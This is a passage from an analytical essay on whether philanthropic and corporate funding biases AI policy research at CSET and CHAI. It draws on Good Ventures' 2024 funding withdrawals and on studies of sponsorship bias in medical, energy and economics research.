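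The evidence is somewhat weaker because Russell spoke as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, not for CHAI, and he still had tenure. It is also unclear whether anyone at Coefficient Giving disagreed with him. Its staff have supported licensing and worried about catastrophe, so it might favor certification.

### Counterexamples and missing papers

A different selection of examples from the same years could suggest that CSET follows its funder. In an article for *Tech Policy Press*, three CSET researchers and Andrew Critch, a founder of BERI, the charity that assists CHAI, treated computing power as "a key factor driving AI progress", in the words of CSET's summary. CSET also says it informed controls on chipmaking equipment. Without the survey and the event, these examples would make CSET look like a reliable supporter of policies that control AI by controlling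 chips.

Both lists would be honest. CSET had published more than 250 reports by the end of 2023, and its staff disagree with one another, so a determined reader can find support for many theories. Most of the examples of independence also come from work that CSET chose to highlight in annual reports and on its website, and a center that wanted to look independent would highlight the same things.

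A more serious problem is that a list of published work can't include papers nobody wrote. Readers can't tell from the public record whether an analyst at CSET considered studying how Anthropic lobbies Congress and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, or whether nobody there ever had the idea.

The researchers in the published examples also did not dispute the funder's most important belief. Open Philanthropy built its AI program on the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Lohn, Musser and Corrigan questioned how AI would progress and which policies would help, but they did not argue that this danger was imaginary, and Russell has argued for years that it is real. A far harder test of independence than any of these would be a long CSET report, released a few months before a grant renewal, that found the risk of catastrophe too small to deserve special policies.

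### A systematic test

In a better study, researchers would examine everything the centers published and decide in advance what counts as agreement with a donor. They would first list disputed propositions, such as "the government should license frontier models" or "the United States should sell fewer advanced chips to China". For each one, they would record what every major donor had said and when, leaving out propositions on which a donor's view was unknown.

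Researchers would then collect reports, articles and testimony from CSET and several comparison centers. Including GovAI would help show whether groups with the same funder tend to agree. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help fund, would be a useful contrast, and so would a center that relied mostly on government money. CHAI would need a different comparison, perhaps between its professors' public statements and those of AI professors without a similar grant.

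An assistant would remove the names of authors, centers and donors from each document. Two people would then independently mark whether it supported a proposition, opposed it or took no position, without knowing who had paid for the work. The researchers would also need to check how far the two agreed beyond chance. If they agreed on 80 percent of the documents and would have agreed on 50 percent by guessing, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which is acceptable but not excellent. A language model could mark the documents cheaply, but the study should use models from more than one company because Google and other AI developers are among the interested parties.

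The comparison is more powerful when it uses the dates of funding changes. If a donor influences conclusions, a center's work should move toward that donor's position after a large gift and away from it after the money ends, by more than other centers' work moves over the same period. Suppose 60 percent of CSET's relevant reports matched the founding funder's position before its grants ran out and 50 percent did afterward, while the figure at comparison centers fell from 55 to 53 percent. CSET's figure would have fallen 8 points more than the others', and the end of the grants might explain that difference. The comparison centers are necessary because ChatGPT and a new president changed everyone's work around the time CSET's funding changed.

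This design could also distinguish pressure from selection. When the funding changes, an author's conclusions should shift if the author responds to pressure, but stay roughly the same if the funder merely picked people who already agreed with it.

Another way to check for deference is to see whether a center's positions change after its funder's do. Between 2022 and 2023, Muehlhauser went from weakly supporting subsidies for chip factories to weakly opposing them, while CSET's funding continued. If CSET's reports had become less supportive of subsidies soon afterward and other centers' reports had not, deference would be a likely explanation. Murdick's letter expressing pride in the CHIPS Act suggests that CSET's reports did not change in this way, but one letter is not enough evidence to be sure.

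The main practical difficulty is finding enough reports. Suppose half of all relevant reports would normally agree with a donor, and funding raised that share to 70 percent at one center. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 190 reports in each of four groups: the funded center before and after the funding, and the comparison centers before and after. If a quarter of CSET's first 250 reports took a position on a disputed proposition, CSET could supply only about 30 for each period, too few to reliably detect even a 40-point shift. The study would have to include many centers that had gained or lost a major donor, and even then it might miss a small effect.

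Counting papers by topic would help identify subjects a center may have avoided. If the share of CSET's work that dealt with antitrust fell after Google's charity became a major donor, while other centers wrote more about it, that would be a reason to investigate. The best source would be a confidential record of every project staff had proposed and the reasons managers gave for rejecting some. A center could let outside researchers read this record without making it public, but it would still omit ideas that analysts were afraid to propose.

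## Accounts from grantees and critics, and the donor's 2024 withdrawal from some causes

People at the centers and at their funder can report things that would not appear in any study of publications, such as an idea that an analyst dropped to please a donor. But they have salaries and grants to protect, and their critics often have grievances or funders of their own.

### Accounts from CSET and its funder

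Soon after taking over CSET in 2025, Helen Toner said in a long ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that the core of its mission was "intellectually independent research" driven by evidence and data. She was describing CSET's purpose, not denying donor pressure, since her host, Jordan Schneider, did not ask whether a donor had ever pressed CSET to change anything. Schneider remarked that much more money was at stake in such research than a few years earlier. In reply, Toner discussed how CSET reaches policymakers and did not mention its own funding.

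Any think tank director would praise the institution's independence, so Toner's more casual remarks are better evidence. She said she came from the AI safety community but most of her team were not "AGI-pilled", meaning roughly that they don't expect AI to match people at nearly everything soon. That possibility is a large part of why the founding funder cares about AI. After six years and more than $100 million, the funder had not filled CSET with people who shared its outlook. More of the staff probably would have shared it if the funder had pressed hard on conclusions, or if CSET's directors had hired only people who agreed with the funder.

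Toner was also hiring someone to work on frontier AI and hoped to expand that work. She told CSET in a separate interview that researchers once had to speculate but can now do concrete work on fairly advanced systems. This is a good reason for the change, but a center seeking new money from donors worried about AI catastrophes would have made the same hire.

Schneider thought that the national security risks of China's progress in AI had been "completely off the radar" for the funders, and that CSET existed only because they trusted Jason Matheny enough to let him persuade them. If he is right, the grantee changed the funder's mind on the subject CSET is now best known for. Schneider is an outsider, but he has an indirect tie to the funder. The Tarbell Center, whose publication Transformer relies on Coefficient Giving, pays for a journalist to work at ChinaTalk for a year.

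Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, wrote in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, some of them about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. He also thought its grantees criticized AI companies too rarely. When readers doubted how often grantees did so, he posted a colleague's list of examples. It included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, a minor mistake that he corrected. The examples also concerned criticism of AI companies, which grantees may find much easier than criticizing the donor.

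Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, agreed in reply that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics. But his best guess was that criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures was more likely to cost someone a grant. Habryka had lost funding from Good Ventures, so he knew the funder well but also had a reason to resent it.

### Politico's reporting on fellows in Washington

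The best-known outside criticism came from Brendan Bordelon, a Politico reporter who covers the technology industry's influence in Washington. In late 2023, he began a series on Open Philanthropy and groups connected to AI safety, according to *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*.

His October report found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows worked for all three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation (summarized in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that it was a conflict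 of interest, and feared the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

The placements are documented, but their effect on policy is open to interpretation. Five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, and Lazzaro presented the fellowships as a new form of the industry's lobbying. That comparison works only if the funder wanted the same policies as the companies. Blumenthal had just proposed licensing for AI, and Muehlhauser had supported licensing that April. A license requirement would restrict AI companies, though it might hurt small ones more than OpenAI.

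Some replies came from people sympathetic to the funder. One commenter in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* called it "very reasonable" to raise the funder's investments, board seats and family ties as a conflict of interest, but had the impression that Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for selfish ends. Readers of that forum had little reason to side with Politico, so the concession about conflicts of interest deserves some weight.

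The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The article also associated effective altruists with support for chip export controls. Politico's sources had feared that the same network would spare technology companies from regulation. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because export controls reduce American chip companies' sales.

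The fellowships matter for how officials judge CSET's work, although neither complaint was about research centers changing their conclusions. A congressional aide whose salary came from Open Philanthropy could recommend a CSET report that Open Philanthropy had also paid for. A senator who didn't know about the shared funder might mistake the aide and the report for two independent sources of advice.

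### The causes Good Ventures left

In June 2024 the donors overruled their advisers, and Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. By default, it would also add no new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said the decision was made by the foundation, "not by the staff of Open Philanthropy", and told grantees that it did not reflect the value of their work.

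Neither organization published a full list of the abandoned causes. Grantees and others pieced one together, partly through an online appeal titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The main areas were:

- the welfare of wild animals;
- the welfare of farmed shrimp and insects;
- the possible moral status of digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection;
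- support for the rationalist community, a movement centered on LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason.

The last two are close to AI safety. Alexander Berger confirmed that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund the subject.

Lightcone's case is the clearest evidence that the donors' preferences could override their advisers' judgment. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*, Pollock quotes Lightcone as saying that Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for groups that did almost any rationalist community building. Pollock reports that Lightcone also believed most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong "very much worth funding". Lightcone was trying to raise money, so it had reason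 to stress its support among experts, but Good Ventures had confirmed the main point, that the decision was its own.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures officially said that it had expanded too fast and that its leaders lacked the time and energy for so many subjects. They wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. Moskovitz went further in public replies to grantees and other critics.

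Moskovitz said that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and that controversial grants used them up. Habryka guessed that the withdrawals were largely about harm to the couple's reputation, or about subjects that seemed weird enough to cause other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, but later objected that people were reducing everything he said to public relations. He also gave reasons specific to each cause. He had not been convinced that money should go to insects ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity.

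Moskovitz also did not want to learn that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. One critic suggested putting money in an independent endowment so that he and his wife would not have to answer for each grant. Moskovitz had once proposed something similar, but his team had persuaded him that it wouldn't work. He pointed to Chesa Boudin, a divisive San Francisco district attorney, whom people associated with the couple because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

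That last argument applies to CSET, whose founding funder gave it mostly general support. A donor who feels responsible for whatever a grantee does has a reason to care about reports he did not choose or read.

Moskovitz also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave every choice to it. Tuna's account of leaving AI grants to others may well describe how CSET and CHAI were funded between 2016 and 2021, but by 2024 the donors were making more of the decisions themselves.

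His comments are unusually good evidence because donors rarely discuss their discomfort with grantees in public and these remarks brought him mostly criticism. But they are incomplete, as he said he was choosing to explain less about specific decisions because each explanation gave people more to attack.

### Notice, exit grants and rescue

Berger apologized to grantees for the surprise, but most of those who described their losses kept their funding for another year or more.

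| Grantee | The founding funder's share of its money | Money already promised | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half | $2 million a year until June 2026 | About $1 million for the rest of 2026 |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | Not public | Funding until August 2025 | About $200,000 a year for 18 months |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90 percent | Funding until the end of 2025 | About one more year |

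All the replacement money came from the Navigation Fund, a foundation that had opened the year before. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, its commitment was not binding and ran only through 2026. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on how wild animals live, thought a renewal for 2027 was moderately likely and funding after that was less likely.

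Despite the rescue, Wild Animal Initiative planned to cut the money it passed on to other researchers from $2 million to $670,000 because it was unsure it could sustain the program, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*. It kept most of its own staff, so researchers at universities bore much of the loss. The group survived, and Animal Charity Evaluators judged in *Wild Animal Initiative* that it had good plans for additional money in 2026 and 2027.

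New York University's program is the closest match to CSET and CHAI because it is also part of a university. Good Ventures' *New York University* (2024) records an "exit grant" of $200,000 in July, a month after the announcement. The Navigation Fund then helped extend the program's funding to about the beginning of 2027, but this did not cover the growth the program had hoped for.

Lightcone had more warning than the others that it would lose funding for part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else. Lightcone later turned to its readers and other donors. It warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows that it passed that minimum, with $1,457,155 toward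 a goal of $2 million.

These groups described their losses while asking for money, which gave them a reason to overstate the danger. The dates and sums are harder to misstate because other funders could check them.

Good Ventures partly reversed its withdrawal in October 2025. Berger announced that it would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a few other subjects. In September 2026 he told Smith that "being weird is a cost" but that supporting unpopular causes was a natural role for philanthropy. The reversal came 16 months after the original announcement, and a small research group without reserves might not have lasted that long.

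### How far the case applies to CSET and CHAI

Good Ventures did not withdraw from AI safety in general or target either center. The episode is still relevant to both because it shows that a small change in a donor's giving can endanger a grantee. Good Ventures cut its giving by less than 5 percent, but one organization lost half its budget and another lost most of its budget. Berger himself called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes.

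CHAI would have been easier to rescue than CSET. Its 2021 grant averaged $2.4 million a year, not much more than Wild Animal Initiative was losing, while CSET's funding averaged about $15 million a year, more than seven times that loss. The Navigation Fund happened to be interested in animals, and a center can't count on finding a new foundation with the right interests when it needs one. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building programs to bring in other donors. Moskovitz, who wanted more donors, was sorry to hear that it might have done so.

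The dispute over conservative politics is more relevant to CSET than shrimp or digital minds are. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of center, because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. One person in the discussion of lost funding replied only that this was false. Another pointed to grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to the American Conservative Union. The American Conservative Union grant dated from 2021, so it is weak evidence of the donors' attitude in 2024.

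In his answer, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but he called Habryka's version far too broad. Good Ventures still funded groups that worked with both parties, including Horizon, and Muehlhauser's team recommended conservative projects to other donors. By his account, CSET could brief Republicans without risking its funding. It might have had more reason to hesitate over a close partnership with a conservative advocacy group, at least until the donors relaxed their position in 2025.

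Grantees may have become more careful in other ways. Habryka told Moskovitz that people at Open Philanthropy felt a chilling effect. Moskovitz accepted that the effect was real, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. This is the closest anyone on the donor's side came to confirming self-censorship, but it concerned the funder's staff rather than its grantees. A smaller sign among grantees comes from a commenter on the animal welfare update, who understood that the Navigation Fund had not listed the charities it was rescuing because at least one feared that being listed would hurt its reputation.

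In late 2024, a CHAI professor planning a workshop on digital minds could easily have learned that the center's main donor disliked the subject. The professor could have chosen another topic without any request from Good Ventures, and might later have told an interviewer, sincerely, that the other topic had seemed more promising. Even the nuclear policy analysts who admitted to self-censorship could report only the self-censorship they had noticed.

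## Studies of sponsored research in other fields

Comparing many sponsored studies with similar studies that had other funding can reveal a bias that the researchers never noticed. Medical researchers have made this comparison hundreds of times, and others have tried it in nutrition, energy policy and economics, but nobody seems to have made it for AI research centers.

### Drug and device trials

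The best-known summary is Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. According to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), the review combines 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

Drug and device trials funded by the product's manufacturer were more likely to find that the product worked. Favorable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored trials as in other trials (risk ratio 1.27, 95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other trials favored a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Favorable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common. In the six papers with data on whether trials' conclusions agreed with their results, agreement was less common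 in sponsored trials (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the slant probably came from how researchers described their results.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks of trial quality could not account for the difference. These checks cover, for example, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting. A company can run a careful trial and still favor its own drug by testing it against a weak dose of a rival, or by publishing only the measurements that came out well. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other ways to bias a trial, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the write-up.

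Bias may not explain all of the gap. Companies usually pay for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so their trials ought to succeed more often. The size of the distortion is also unclear. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* points out that nineteen of the papers compared how large a benefit the two kinds of trial reported, but in ways too different for their results to be combined.

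Trial results also seem to depend on whether a company is the only funder. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. This difference could be a reason to diversify funding, or it may arise because public funders join companies in the trials whose outcomes are harder to predict.

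A drug company earns money from a particular result, while the founding funder of CSET and CHAI has no AI product to sell. The funder's stake in Anthropic makes it somewhat more like a drug sponsor, and a chip maker that gives to CSET is closer still when CSET writes about chip exports. Even so, the 27 percent gap can't be applied to either center. The finding about quality checks is more useful, because a CSET report can have accurate footnotes and sound statistics and still have a slant that reviewers would miss.

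### Research that leaves more to judgment

The sponsorship effect seems to be much larger where researchers have more choices. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical meta-analyses from 1998 to 2023. Overall, industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant findings that helped the sponsor. The difference was small in randomized trials, but in observational studies, where researchers observe outcomes without assigning treatments, the odds of such findings were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship.

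Odds overstate the difference somewhat. If half of independent observational studies favored a product, odds 22.4 times higher would mean that about 96 percent of sponsored ones did. That is still a large gap, and AI policy papers are more like observational studies than trials. Policy researchers choose the cases, comparisons and time period, usually without having to commit to any of them in advance.

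Review articles, which weigh a whole body of research, depend on judgment even more. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (2016) covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with one of the 23 others. Three of the four industry reviews had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 others. The risk ratio for favorable results is about 17, but this estimate is very rough because only four reviews were sponsored, and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 127.

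### University energy centers

The published study whose subjects most closely match CSET covers other university policy centers. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) examined 26 centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They scored about 1.17 million sentences that mentioned an energy source using VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text sounds.

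Centers with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables. Their tone was about as positive as that of the American Gas Association, a trade group. Centers that relied less on such money wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Centers funded by fossil fuel companies also wrote more positively when they named their own donors.

Jason Bordoff, who works at one of the centers described as fossil-funded, and the economist Geoffrey Heal wrote a detailed rebuttal, *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it rates "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as very positive. They also found that about a third of the "sentences" from Bordoff's center were stray text from PDF files, such as page headers and table entries. The second-highest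 score went to a list of references.

Bordoff and Heal had ChatGPT judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 passages from that center. It rated 24 percent positive and 65 percent neutral, while VADER had rated 68 percent positive. They did not report the same test on the comparison centers, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two groups would remain with ChatGPT's ratings.

Their complaint about the comparison is more damaging, because many of the centers with less fossil fuel funding study mainly climate change, while Bordoff's also covers markets and geopolitics. A paper on Russia's gas exports will sound different from one on methane leaks, regardless of who funds them. Almond, Du and Papp also found that the centers with less fossil fuel funding were more favorable toward oil, the opposite of what one would expect if donors were buying good publicity.

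Bordoff's center has an obvious interest in the matter, but outsiders can check these objections, which are strong enough that the study can't establish that sponsorship affected conclusions. The critique has gone through several versions, and Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* records that they submitted one to the journal and posted a later one online in September 2025. The page also describes donations to the center as general-use gifts, much like the founding funder's money at CSET.

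In the study, only 23 percent of the reports that the centers at MIT, Columbia and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged any funding, a finding that does not depend on VADER.

### Funders with a policy to defend

A philanthropist is perhaps more like a public body that believes in its own policies than like a company. Barrios and colleagues found only two studies in economics that measured the effect of conflicts of interest on published results, and in both the funder or employer was such a public body.

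Asatryan and colleagues found in 2020 that government-funded studies tended to report larger fiscal multipliers, which measure how much public spending raises economic output. In 2021, Fabo and colleagues found that economists affiliated with central banks reported larger benefits from quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy.

These results are about conclusions, not just topics, and they suggest that a funder's beliefs can be associated with a slant in research even when nobody involved is selling anything. But the central bank economists were judging their own employer's policy, and employment is a closer tie than a university grant. Selection may also contribute to the slant, because economists who think quantitative easing works may be more inclined to join a central bank. There would be a similar selection effect at CHAI if the people who applied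 were those who worry about AI catastrophes.

Evidence from think tanks is weaker because it consists mostly of interviews, such as those in which nuclear policy analysts admitted to self-censorship. The same study also covered donors. According to Inkstick, a grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said, "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce." The company wanted to improve its brand and hoped grantees would hesitate to say anything that might harm it. One manager's account doesn't establish what CSET's new corporate supporters, such as Apple and Nvidia, want from it, but it does show that a donor with little interest in research can still hope to influence it.

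### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest made matters worse. Just under 150 undergraduates took part. Some estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advice from others who had examined it closely.

All the estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators who received this conflicted advice learned about the incentive.

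| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it, compared with about $3 for those who didn't know. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so the warned estimators still made the highest guesses.

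In later experiments for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined two reasons advisers might do this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which they feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation reduced biased advice, but disclosure did not. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms may limit the harm, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

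The advisers' behavior probably doesn't apply well to research centers. CSET analysts get no bonus when a reader believes their reports, and they sign those reports publicly and may have to defend them for years. Listing donors on a website is also quite different from telling one person about one's own incentive. The estimators' difficulty is more applicable, because a congressional aide who learns that Google's charity gave CSET $2 million has no way to know how much, if at all, to distrust what CSET writes about Google.

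### How much readers discount

Barrios and colleagues surveyed leading economists, other academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then learned of a randomly chosen conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

On average, trust fell by 28 percent. Barrios and colleagues then estimated how much less a conflicted paper is worth to readers than an identical paper without a conflict. This discount is larger than the fall in trust because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts, and mark them all down a little in advance. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, then:

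$$\text{discount} = \frac{r}{1 - \lambda(1 - r)}$$

Researchers found potential conflicts in 39 percent of recent papers in the *American Economic Review*. With *r* = 0.28 and *λ* = 0.39, the discount is 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or 39 percent, which matches their published average.

The kind of conflict of interest affected trust more than the amount of money did. In a description of research on a financial trading strategy, a consulting fee from an interested company reduced trust by 40 percent and a research grant reduced it by 34 percent. A $1 million fee reduced trust only slightly more than a $10,000 fee. An author's political ties reduced trust by 17 percent on average, and findings that agreed with the author's earlier work reduced it by 12 percent. None of the descriptions featured a philanthropist with strong views, but these last two conflicts are the most similar, so funding from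 such a donor might reduce trust less than funding from a company.

Trust fell most, by 52 percent, when a company that had supplied data could review the paper before publication. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12 percent. CSET and CHAI could build trust by stating for each report that no donor had a right to review it. CSET would also have to explain how that is consistent with offering early copies to paying members of its Forum.

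The exact percentages deserve some caution. Respondents chose phrases such as "somewhat" or "seriously," which the researchers converted to changes of 20 and 50 percent. Only 18 percent of the leading economists and 8 percent of the others replied. Doubting a hypothetical finding is also easier than acting on the doubt. In one study that Barrios and colleagues cite, disclosing an author's conflict of interest made a paper only 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to be included in a list of important medical research for family doctors. In another, internists were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after a government-funded one.

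Experts were also too lenient toward authors in their own field. When an author had earned $400,000 as a company's expert witness in a merger case, specialists in competition economics reduced their trust by 23 percent and finance specialists by 39 percent. When the paid author worked in finance, the finance specialists reduced their trust less than the competition specialists did. People in AI safety may therefore be poor judges of how much their field's main funder affects it.

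### Company money in AI research

Research on AI academics has mostly counted their financial ties without measuring the effects of those ties. The best-known count is Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It checks whether computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received funding from any of 14 firms, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

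Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the firms. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. Counting past jobs at the firms and graduate funding from them raised the shares to 84 percent overall and 97 percent for the ethics group.

These percentages leave out 118 professors whose funding was unknown. The 52 percent would be 29 percent if none of them had received company money and 73 percent if all of them had. A small award from years ago also counts the same as a large current grant. At Berkeley, where CHAI is based, 18 of the 45 professors with known funding had received company money, the lowest share of the four universities.

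Abdalla and Abdalla's figures also cast doubt on the idea that companies single out ethicists. Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 of 83 (58 percent) had company funding, the same share as among ethicists. The companies may have been funding AI research in general, including the ethicists' work. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, and they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

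The tobacco analogy annoyed many readers. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial." In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Mohamed Abdalla described another common criticism, that researchers know who pays them and can correct for any bias. He replied that studies in other fields show a bias anyway, and the medical evidence supports him. He partly accepted another objection, that a PhD scholarship would hardly steer someone's research 20 years later. He had counted such funding to show how many professors had been exposed to the companies' ideas.

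A newer count is lower because it covers papers instead of careers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent acknowledged funding from large technology companies and 51 percent from public or nonprofit funders. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true figures are probably higher, since authors don't always name their funders.

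About 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. The funding may have paid for better computers and attracted more attention, or companies may have picked stronger researchers. The data end in 2022, before ChatGPT changed the industry. They also combine governments with foundations, so they can't show how much of the field depends on a single philanthropist.

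### Effects on the choice of topic

Social media research offers better evidence of what correlates with company funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Forty-nine percent of the papers had such ties, but readers could have identified only 20 percent from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

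Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The first topic puts more of the blame on users, the second on companies. For mental health and political behavior, the share of papers with ties was about what would be expected by chance.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not determine whether company support changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies. Companies also have the data that some kinds of study need. The study defined ties broadly, so a past collaboration with someone at Microsoft counted even if the paper was about the platform X. But it missed ties that leave no public trace, such as consulting work and unrestricted gifts.

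*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, suggests how industry influence might also affect conclusions. It compares the statistical standards in different studies by Meta's researchers. One study of Facebook's benefits to well-being used a lenient threshold for significance, a *p*-value below 0.1. A study with outside academics of Facebook's effect on the 2020 election used a stricter standard. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, but the result was no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The corrected value, 0.076, would have passed the lenient threshold. The correction was good practice, so the example doesn't prove bad faith, but it shows how two defensible choices can make benefits easier to find than harms.

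The findings about research topics apply more directly to a philanthropist than the drug-trial findings do, because a funder can prefer some questions over others without having a product to sell. They also give some support to the worry that a field with one main donor will share that donor's blind spots.
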